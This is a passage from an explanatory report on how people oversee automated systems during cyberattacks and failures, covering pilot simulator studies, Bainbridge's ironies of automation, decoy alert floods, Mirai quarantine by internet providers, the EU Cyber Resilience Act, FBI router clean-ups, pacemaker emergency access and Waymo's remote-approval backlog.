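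In their first response to the ground warning, twenty pilots aborted a safe landing, as the attacker wanted. Requiring human approval would not have prevented this, because the attack worked by provoking the pilots themselves. The extra fuel costs about $77 for a smaller Boeing airliner, by the researchers' estimate, but diverting to another airport can cost an airline £10,000 to £80,000. The pilots were still right to climb, because they had seconds to decide and ignoring a real warning could have caused a crash.

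### Student pilots with a false position

Pilots may not notice an attack that changes their instrument readings without setting off an alarm. Durieux, Taylor and colleagues tested this with 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna 172, a small propeller aircraft (*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, 2025). On one flight, false satellite positioning steered the students towards the wrong airport, and on another, towards the wrong one of two parallel runways. On a third, the displayed airspeed dropped to zero soon after take-off.

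The students took 46.7 seconds on average to react. The seven beginners averaged 52 seconds, the 14 with a private licence 47, and the nine most advanced 42. More experienced students also had significantly fewer failures and dangerous outcomes. The difference in reaction times is less certain than the researchers' significance test implies, because the critical value they report is not the right one for three groups totalling 30 people.

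Students who reacted quickly did not necessarily find the cause. All the students seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. That mistake can be harmless if it makes a pilot distrust the false reading and check another instrument. But some students believed the false airspeed, or started the procedure for a failed instrument while ignoring gauges that were working. A wrong diagnosis can also leave the attacker in the system, as it did at the Saudi refinery after the June shutdown.

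The correct information was on the instrument panel throughout. The moving map showed the aircraft's true position, because the researchers could not falsify it, and the engine gauges contradicted the false airspeed. But the students spent about 71 per cent of their viewing time on the main flight instruments, where the false readings appeared. Students who looked there more tended to notice the problem slightly later, although the correlation was weak.

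The test's results are hard to apply to real flights. The test excluded air traffic controllers and backup systems, either of which might have alerted the students, and some students took risks that they would probably avoid in a real aircraft. Durieux and colleagues also report that students at every level looked for evidence that confirmed their first guess. However, a single analyst made those judgements without a validated measure, and the researchers treat them only as ideas for further research.

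Smith and colleagues review two earlier simulator studies that had similarly mixed results. In one, pilots noticed most of the attacks on navigation and flight-management systems but missed some. In the other, an attack on ground-based navigation reduced the pilots' ability to monitor their instruments, but a warning helped. A utility could easily apply the second finding by telling its operators when a government agency reports attacks on the equipment they use.

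### Why people supervise automation badly

Pilots at least fly often. An operator who supervises a well-automated plant may go months without touching the controls. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Her argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.
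2. The remaining work includes taking over when something unusual goes wrong, which requires more skill than ordinary running.
3. Operators lose that skill because the automation does the ordinary running for them.
4. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the process when they take over, because they have not been controlling it.

Suppose software has run the water plant's pumps for five years, then one night hands control to the operator because two sensors disagree. She has to work out which sensor is wrong while running the pump by hand, and she has done neither since her training. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking over. The water plant's operator gets no such time, and half an hour of preparation would use up most of the 50 minutes she has before an overflow.

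Closer supervision is not an easy remedy. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Monitoring therefore has to rely on an automatic alarm, and people may not notice if the alarm stops working. Requiring staff to write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without thinking about them.

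Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe at the water plant starts to leak, the controller runs the inlet pump for longer, and the tank's level stays between 60 and 90 per cent. With the town drawing 40 cubic metres an hour, the leak could grow to 60 cubic metres an hour before the pump could no longer keep up. An operator running the pump by hand would probably notice much earlier that the tank was filling slowly.

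Bainbridge's paper argues from examples rather than an experiment, and displays have improved greatly since 1983, but its logic still holds wherever people take over only in emergencies. The argument doesn't support full automation either, since designers can't automate a response to a problem they haven't foreseen. It implies that a utility can't make its software safe just by assigning someone to watch it.

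### When trusting the software is reasonable

Automation bias, or accepting software's output unchecked, can lead an operator to miss an attack because the software raised no alarm, or to approve a harmful action because the software recommended it.

The habit of accepting the software's recommendations is hard to break because it usually works. Suppose the software at the water plant is right 99 times in 100, and the operator, judging for herself, would be right 95 times. If she accepts every recommendation, she makes one mistake instead of five and doesn't have to check anything. A manager who looked only at results might praise her for it.

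If an operator approves everything the software proposes, her approval doesn't protect the plant, because she also approves the one mistake in 100 that she is there to catch. The risk is greater during an attack, because an intruder who can falsify the software's data will try to cause a mistake when it would do the most damage. A utility should therefore judge her by how many of the software's mistakes she catches, not by how often she and the software are both right.

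An operator who has just seen the software make a bad mistake may overcorrect and reject its next good recommendation, just as the airline pilots lost trust in systems that had given false warnings. She needs to know under what conditions the software fails, which she can't learn from general advice to trust it more or to trust it less.

### Attacks on what the operator sees

Some attackers have designed their attacks to deceive operators. Stuxnet replayed normal readings on operators' screens while it changed the speed of Iranian centrifuges, according to *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*. The mechanical stress damaged the centrifuges gradually, so operators could have mistaken the failures for ordinary breakdowns.

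Concentrating harder would not have helped operators during the Stuxnet attack if they had only those screens. They needed a source of information that the attacker didn't control. The student pilots had the true information available but didn't always use it, a problem that requires training or a better display.

Noticing an attack also does little good if operators can't stop it. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, operators watched intruders move the cursors on their screens and open breakers, but the operators were locked out of the controls.

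### Burying an attack in decoys

An attacker can also leave the real alarm on the screen and surround it with false ones. In *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, Huang and Zhu (2021) define an IDoS attack as one that uses many feints to exhaust an operator's attention. For example, an intruder might make repeated failed logins to a database while slowly changing the temperature of a reactor. The failed logins produce so many alerts that the operator has no time for the temperature alarm.

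In Huang and Zhu's model, feints and real attacks arrive at random intervals, and each produces an alert with a label such as its source or urgency. The operator needs time to inspect an alert, and new ones distract her. Huang and Zhu find that the chance of an incomplete inspection depends on the product of the demand for her attention and its supply.

A simplified version shows why the product matters. Suppose alerts reach the water plant's operator at random, on average every three minutes, and each new one makes her abandon the last. If an inspection takes 10 minutes, her chance of finishing it is

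e^(−alerts per minute × minutes needed) = e^(−(1/3) × 10) ≈ 3.6 per cent

Halving either the number of alerts or the time each inspection takes raises the chance to 19 per cent. A tool that gathers the relevant readings on one screen can therefore help a utility as much as removing half the alerts, if it halves inspection time.

In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) propose making some alerts less noticeable. In the simplified example, the screen might display only every fourth alert. The operator would then finish 57 per cent of her inspections, but she would never see three-quarters of the alerts. Her chance of fully inspecting the one real alert would be four times as high as before, but still only about 14 per cent.

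Their system does better by choosing which alerts to play down according to their labels. It uses reinforcement learning to learn which categories to play down for a particular operator, based on the results of her inspections. The model includes her expertise and the effect of stress, on the assumption that people perform best under moderate pressure. In simulations, the system reduced the risk from decoy attacks by up to 20 per cent.

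That gain is modest and comes from simulated operators. An attacker who learned which categories the system played down could also put the real attack in one of them. Huang and Zhu found that the most destructive floods of decoys took more resources than they were worth to the attacker. But failed logins take few resources to produce, so a utility shouldn't count on this to limit attackers.

A flood of alerts is evidence that something is wrong. The operator of the water plant can conclude from 20 failed logins an hour that she should look at the tank, without inspecting each login. The utility could give high-level and chlorine alarms their own sound and telephone number, so that network alerts wouldn't hide them, however many there were.

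### Instruments that an attacker can't reach

Bainbridge called it "ironic but sensible" to show the most important readings on directly wired displays and leave the detail to computer screens. She was thinking of computer failures, but the advice works against attackers too. A speed gauge with its own sensor and wiring might have shown the Iranian operators that their centrifuges were running at the wrong speed.

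Similarly, lights beside airport runways show pilots whether they are too high or too low, independently of the radio beam that guides landings. Under the false beam, the lights would have shown that the aircraft was too high. Most pilots aborted the landing in time, although fog could have hidden the lights until much later.

This remedy has limits. The student pilots had independent instruments in front of them and didn't always look at them. When two instruments disagree, people also have to know which to believe. If a wired gauge at the water plant read 95 per cent and the screen showed 70, the operator could tell that something was wrong, but not what. Operators could follow a rule of stopping the inlet pump if either reading is above 90 per cent, because a needless stop is easy to undo.

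Where a gauge is placed also matters. One on the pump room wall doesn't help an operator who is asleep at home unless it has a separate way to call her, such as the telephone dialler described earlier.

### Drills that include real alarms

All 30 airline pilots found the attack scenarios useful, and 28 thought simulator training for cyberattacks could be valuable. This is weak evidence that the training works, since the experimenter asked the questions in person and nobody tested the pilots again later.

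Other research, on failures rather than attacks, gives better reasons for drills. Two studies that Smith and colleagues cite found that pilots struggled with even familiar procedures when an aircraft stalled in unexpected conditions. Another argued that varied and unpredictable training improves how pilots handle surprises. Drills held at predictable times would therefore lose much of their value.

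Some of the airline pilots warned that training with false alarms might lead crews to ignore real ones. A water utility could reduce this risk by running some drills in which a tank really is overflowing and others in which an attacker has only made it look that way. Operators would succeed in both kinds of drill by checking an independent reading.

Bainbridge adds that nobody can rehearse an unknown fault. Drills should therefore teach general strategies, such as putting the process in a safe state before looking for the cause. She considers a very simple simulator good enough for learning how a process behaves. Operators need a realistic one only to practise fast, precise reactions, so staff at a small utility could practise controlling the water tank on an ordinary laptop.

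Drills would also slowly supply the numbers that the earlier calculation assumed. If the operator caught 11 of 12 simulated attacks in a year, her true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 62 per cent to nearly 100. Utilities with similar plants could pool their results to get a better estimate sooner.

### Fewer alarms and better explanations

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used a simulated formaldehyde plant to test whether people respond better when software filters out less important alarms. The researchers analysed results from 87 of the 92 participants, who were mostly chemical engineering students. They divided the participants into four groups with different kinds of support and gave everyone the same three equipment faults. The hardest fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for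 18 minutes, until a colleague could repair the cooling system.

During the alarm flood, the 23 people with filtered alarms made significantly fewer errors than the 22 without (p = 0.034). The groups' errors did not differ significantly on the two easier faults. This pattern would suit a utility, which needs filtering most when there are many alarms.

The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers made 31 comparisons between these two groups, so one or two would probably look significant even if the filter did nothing. The people with filtered alarms were also less accurate when they adjusted the cooling system. The study tested participants on faults rather than attacks, and an intruder might cause the filter to remove the one alarm that mattered. A plant could limit that danger by never filtering out alarms that come from safety devices.

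Better explanations might help an operator decide what to do about the alarms that remain. In their overview of attacks on human judgement, Huang and Zhu recommend that an AI assistant in a power-grid control room state the likely consequences of an operator's actions, because she may not estimate the risk correctly in time. They also recommend making the assistant easy to dismiss. At the water plant, a request to stop the dosing pump could come with a warning that untreated water would enter the tank immediately.

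But an explanation takes time to read and more work to check. Bainbridge described a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too. She concluded that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even when another method would be more efficient. Systems like the reset agent from KTH, which combines 500 guesses every 30 seconds, would have to give up some efficiency to meet this requirement.

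An explanation based on falsified data can be clear and consistent but still wrong. The message "The level is steady at 70 per cent" would reassure an operator whose tank was about to overflow. A more useful message would include which sensor the figure came from, when it last changed, and whether any independent instrument gave a similar reading. The operator could then see that the reading had not changed for an hour although the pump was running.

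### Regular time at the controls

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Where that is impractical, she wanted them to practise on a simulator. She also thought the most reliable automation might need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

The water plant's operator could fill the tank by hand once a week and learn that the level rises by 12 percentage points an hour at ordinary demand. If the screen later stuck at 70 per cent while the pump was running, she might notice within half an hour that the level should have reached 76. The tank would not pass 90 for another 70 minutes, so she could find the attack before it had any physical effect.

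This works only when she is watching. A manual session also carries a small risk that she will let the tank overflow, which the float switch at 95 per cent guards against. The sessions take time from a very small staff, and managers may cut the sessions because nothing visibly goes wrong when they do.

Operators sometimes practice manual control without permission. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She thought this showed that skilled workers value their skill, including the confidence that they can take over. A utility that scheduled the practice could at least choose a safe time for it.

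## Who oversees devices in homes, hospitals and vehicles

Regular practice helps an operator whose job is to watch one process. Nobody has that job for a household camera or router, and most people buy such devices expecting to ignore them once they work.

### Why owners make poor supervisors

Mirai, a family of malware that became notorious in 2016, searches the internet for devices that still have their factory passwords. It adds them to a botnet, a group of infected devices that an attacker controls together, often to flood a website with traffic until it fails. An infected camera can keep filming, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. Verstegen (2019) notes that home users often fail to detect or remove Mirai.

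An alert would help only if the person who receives it could assess the threat and choose a response. Pasquale, Ramkumar and colleagues (2023), in *Sustainable Adaptive Security*, give the example of a home with a smart lock, where an unfamiliar device joins the Wi-Fi network and could send the lock a command to open. The tenant may know that the device is a speaker she has just bought. But if it isn't hers, she may lack the expertise to choose between blocking its commands to the lock, removing it from the network and strengthening the Wi-Fi password.

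The owner also has little to gain from acting. If 100,000 infected cameras do $1 million of damage to a company's website, each camera accounts for $10 of damage, and the company bears the loss. An owner who spends an evening finding and resetting her camera gives up time worth more than $10 and gets almost nothing in return. Even for society as a whole, the evening would be poorly spent if it prevented only one such attack, although a camera may take part in many. An update that costs a few cents per device is much easier to justify.

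There is a strong case for letting someone other than a device's owner intervene. The maker can install an update, an internet provider can restrict the connection, and the police can remove malware under a court order.

### Updates that the maker installs

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires makers of connected products, where applicable, to turn on automatic security updates before sale and install them within an "appropriate timeframe", which the Act doesn't define in days. Makers must also notify owners of available updates, let them postpone an update temporarily, and give them an easy way to opt out of automatic updates. The preamble adds that owners should be able to approve the download and installation as a final step.

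A single settings menu could therefore offer automatic action, a delay or prior approval. The default matters most because it applies to owners who never open the menu.

The preamble exempts products whose users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, especially in industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations. A household thermostat would normally update itself, but the water plant's controller would not. The distinction is sensible because the plant has someone who can choose a safe time for the update, and a household usually doesn't.

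Some other rules in the Act give owners fewer reasons to opt out. Makers must supply security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, so an owner need not accept a redesigned app to get a security fix. Makers must also generally support a product for at least five years, or for its expected life if that is shorter.

These duties under the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. The EU postponed the AI Act's oversight duties, but the Cyber Resilience Act date had not changed as of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products already on the market before that date only if someone substantially modifies them, so a camera sold in 2026 may never have to meet the update rule.

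A separate reporting duty already applies, including to older products. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that since 11 September 2026, makers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours. The Act excludes medical devices and type-approved cars, which fall under other EU laws.

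Automatic updates can also damage many devices at once. In August 2017, the US company LockState sent a faulty update to some of its smart locks, and about 500 could no longer connect to its servers. Without that connection, the company couldn't repair them remotely, so customers had to send back part of the lock or wait for a replacement.

The right to opt out would have been little use to those customers, because they couldn't have known that the update was faulty. Postponing the update for a week would have protected them, but only because other people's locks would have failed first. A maker can provide the same protection by staggering updates, as suggested earlier for water plants. It can also keep the old software on each device and revert to it automatically if the new version fails to connect.

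### Quarantine by an internet provider

An update can't help if the maker has gone out of business or the owner hasn't changed the factory password. An internet provider can still act, because it can identify the customer behind an infected connection. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, found that more than 87 per cent of Mirai-infected addresses were in consumer broadband networks.

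Researchers worked with a European internet provider that quarantines customers with infected devices in a "walled garden", which blocks nearly all internet access. Customers could reach only 41 approved web domains, including antivirus tools, webmail and online banking. If they tried to visit any other site, they saw a warning and cleanup instructions.

Quarantined customers could restore their connection at once by filling in a form describing the steps they had taken, or they could ask the provider's staff to release them. Otherwise, the provider released them automatically after 30 days. Customers who were quarantined repeatedly within 30 days could no longer use the form.

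From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned customers with newly infected devices to quarantine with a clearer notice, an email with the same advice, or no notice for 14 days. They also had results for customers who received the provider's standard quarantine notice earlier in 2017.

| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, clearer notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
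| Quarantine, standard notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The researchers counted a customer as clean only if the infection also went undetected for the following 21 days. Quarantine with the clearer notice did significantly better than no notice (p = 0.036), but email made no measurable difference. The two versions of the quarantine notice did not differ significantly, so the quarantine itself probably mattered more than the wording.

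Quarantine shortened the typical infection by 40 hours, but it accounts for only about 18 percentage points of the 92 per cent clean-up rate, since 74 per cent of customers who received no notice also became clean. Mirai is usually stored only in a device's temporary memory, so switching the device off removes it. Quarantine might help more against malware that survives a restart, but that malware would also be harder to remove.

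Restarting a device doesn't fix the weak password that let Mirai infect it. In the researchers' laboratory, Mirai reinfected most of the vulnerable devices within an hour of a restart. But only five of the 97 customers who received the standard notice showed signs of infection in the five months after the tracking period. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference between the laboratory and customer results.

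Many customers removed the infection without understanding the problem. The notice couldn't identify the infected device, and about a third of those in quarantine said they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which can't clean an infected camera. Around 40 per cent said they had disconnected a device. Customers who felt confident about computer security were no more successful at removing the infection.

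Bouwmeester, Rodríguez and colleagues (*The Thing Doesn't Have a Name*, 2021) later watched remotely as customers tried to follow clean-up advice at home, and only four of 17 completed every step. Quarantine seems to work mainly by giving people a reason to act, and almost any action that includes unplugging the infected device is enough to remove Mirai.

Quarantine also causes problems for the customer. Of the 137 quarantined customers in the 2019 study, 22 told the provider that they couldn't work, and some were running small businesses on home connections. A strict quarantine could cut off a burglar alarm or a heart monitor that reports to a clinic, and the provider might not know that the home had either. Blocking only traffic to known malicious addresses would be safer for such homes, but it would give the owner less reason to act.

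The provider has its own reasons to limit quarantines. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, and six threatened to cancel their contracts, while most of the benefit went to the botnet's potential victims. The provider never quarantined business customers, whose infections lasted far longer, with a median of 198 hours. Çetin and colleagues suggest that businesses restart their devices less often, so the lack of quarantine may not be the only cause.

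The release form is a good compromise between automatic action and the owner's control. The provider acts first, and the owner can reverse the decision immediately, but she loses that option if she keeps using it without fixing the problem. People who need another attempt also use the form often. Çetin, Altena and colleagues counted 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers with various kinds of malware over about seven months.

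### Clean-up under a court order

US authorities have changed people's devices directly. In January 2024, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted malware from hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. Hackers working for the Chinese state had used the routers as part of a botnet to conceal attacks on critical infrastructure. The FBI also blocked the routers from communicating with the rest of the botnet. Most of the routers were Cisco and Netgear models so old that the makers no longer issued security updates.

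A second operation, announced in February 2024, removed Russian military intelligence from Ubiquiti routers that still had their factory passwords. The FBI used malware already on the routers to copy and delete malicious files, then changed the firewall rules to block remote management. In September 2024, the department announced a third operation, against a botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices worldwide. The FBI took over the botnet's control servers and sent commands that disabled the malware.

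Judges approved these operations in advance, without the device owners' consent. Since 2016, US court rules have let a single judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in many districts at once. Critics object that the police are entering and altering the property of victims rather than suspects, and that the owners learn of it only afterwards. A mistake under one warrant could also damage hundreds of devices.

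Supporters reply that asking owners first would warn the intruders, and that many owners would never answer. The failure of email in the quarantine experiment supports the second point. To get a judge's approval, the FBI also has to describe the proposed change to someone whose job is to question it, unlike an owner. But a judge may know no more about router software than the owner does, so it matters that the FBI tests the change on the same router models first, as the Justice Department said the FBI did in the Chinese case.

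The FBI deliberately limited its changes to the routers. In the first operation, owners could undo the block by restarting the router, although this left it open to reinfection. In the second, they could restore remote management. The FBI could not make an obsolete router permanently safe, so the owner still had to decide whether to replace it.

The case for cleaning up a device without its owner's consent is much weaker when the device has physical effects. If a clean-up crashes a router, the household loses its internet connection until someone restarts the router. If it crashes a boiler in January or an insulin pump, somebody could be hurt before anyone knows why the device stopped. A court asked to approve such an operation should want evidence that the device will keep working safely if the clean-up fails.

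### When a doctor needs to get past the lock

Patients depend on some devices so heavily that blocking the wrong person can be as dangerous as admitting an attacker. A heart implant such as a pacemaker or defibrillator has a radio link that lets doctors adjust it. An implant that accepts commands only from the patient's own clinic keeps strangers out, but if the patient collapses in another city, it also blocks the emergency doctor who has to change the settings within minutes.

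Researchers have proposed several ways to let her in:

- *A wearable shield* blocks radio commands to the implant while the patient wears it. In an emergency, the doctor takes it off. Researchers at MIT and the University of Massachusetts Amherst built a prototype in 2011.
- *A closeness test* accepts commands only from equipment within a few centimetres of the patient, or touching the skin.
- *A heartbeat match* requires the doctor's equipment to measure the patient's pulse by touch. The implant measures it at the same moment and grants access if the two agree.
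- *A carried code* gives the doctor a password from a bracelet, card or tattoo.

Each of these designs can let an attacker in or keep a doctor out. The patient may forget the shield or let its battery run down, which leaves the implant open. An attacker might use stronger radio equipment to extend the range of a closeness test, or estimate a pulse from video of the patient's skin. A bracelet can get lost in a car crash, and anyone who photographs it has the code. The implant can't recognise a legitimate doctor, so every design relies on something an attacker could imitate.

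Physical closeness is still the most promising basis for emergency access to an implant. An attacker standing next to an unconscious patient can do harm without hacking anything, so a design that requires physical contact adds little danger and stops attacks from across the street or over the internet. Doctors already rely on a simple version, in which they hold a magnet over the implant. This makes many pacemakers pace at a fixed rate and suspends shocks from many defibrillators. The magnet needs no password or network and allows only a few actions.

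A limited emergency mode could work in a similar way. The emergency doctor might be able to choose a standard safe setting, while permanent changes would still need the clinic's credentials. This would not help an unusual patient for whom the standard setting is wrong.

Hospitals have a related problem with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a programmed rate. If security software flags a pump as possibly infected, restarting it could interrupt a drug that keeps the patient's blood pressure up. Disconnecting the pump from the network is usually safer, if it keeps running at its set rate and a nurse can change that rate at the bedside. The software should also alert the nurse, who can check the rate against the prescription and fetch another pump. The patient can't decide what to do about the pump, and the hospital's security team needs the nurse's help to decide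 safely.

### When a fleet of vehicles asks for approval

Driverless taxis have professional supervisors, but far fewer supervisors than cars. On 20 December 2025, a power cut that did not involve an attack put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

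According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day. But so many sent requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It said it would adapt them to the fleet's current size and give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

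Remote approval can quickly fall behind when many cars send requests at once. Suppose a fleet has 20 remote workers who each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary evening, the cars send 10 requests a minute and the workers are busy a quarter of the time. During a power outage, the cars send 60 a minute, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A car that sends a request at that point will wait 15 minutes before a worker can start on it.

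Ten more workers would be enough to keep up, but on ordinary evenings the 30 workers would be idle five-sixths of the time, and a larger power cut could still overwhelm them. The water plant's operator doesn't face this problem because she has only one tank, but a company that supervises 1,000 tanks from a single control room would face it if one attack or faulty update affected them all.

An attacker could also create the backlog on purpose. This would be like the flood of decoy alerts described earlier, except that the requests would come from the company's own vehicles and each one might be genuine.

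A supervisor could instead approve one rule for a whole district, such as having cars treat every dark traffic light as a four-way stop for the next two hours. That takes one decision rather than thousands, but a mistake would affect every car in the district. The supervisor would need better information than for a single junction, and a quick way to withdraw the rule.

The company also has to decide what a car does while it waits. A car that stops in the middle of a junction can block an ambulance, while pulling over beforehand mostly inconveniences the passengers. Waymo's account is weak evidence on how well either policy works, because the company did not report how many cars waited or for how long. The 7,000 crossings do suggest that the cars could handle most dark junctions, so many of the confirmations may have added delay without much improving safety.

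### Decisions owners can usefully keep

An owner is usually the best judge of when an interruption would do the least harm. She knows when she is about to leave for the airport in a car that is due to restart for an update, or when her father is asleep in a room heated by a networked boiler. Makers should let her postpone most updates, within a time limit that is shorter when attackers are already exploiting the flaw the update fixes. The Cyber Resilience Act gives her the right to postpone but doesn't set such a limit.

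A tenant can also say which devices are hers. Pasquale and colleagues suggest that a home security system describe a new device and ask her whether she trusts it. That question is much easier than how to configure a network, but answering it becomes a burden if devices keep joining. A trusted speaker can also still have a security flaw, so her trust should let it play music without automatically letting it open the front door.

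The owner should also keep the choice to disconnect a device. A washing machine can do its main job offline, and a lock should open with an ordinary key when its software fails. If she wants to refuse security updates permanently, taking the device off the internet would protect other people from her decision. Manufacturers can make disconnecting realistic by designing products whose basic functions work offline.

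Patients may want a say in how emergency access works, since they live with the bracelet, the shield or the small risk of an open radio link. A patient who often travels alone might reasonably accept an implant that is easier for strangers to access. She should make that choice with her doctor before the device is implanted, because she may be unconscious in an emergency.
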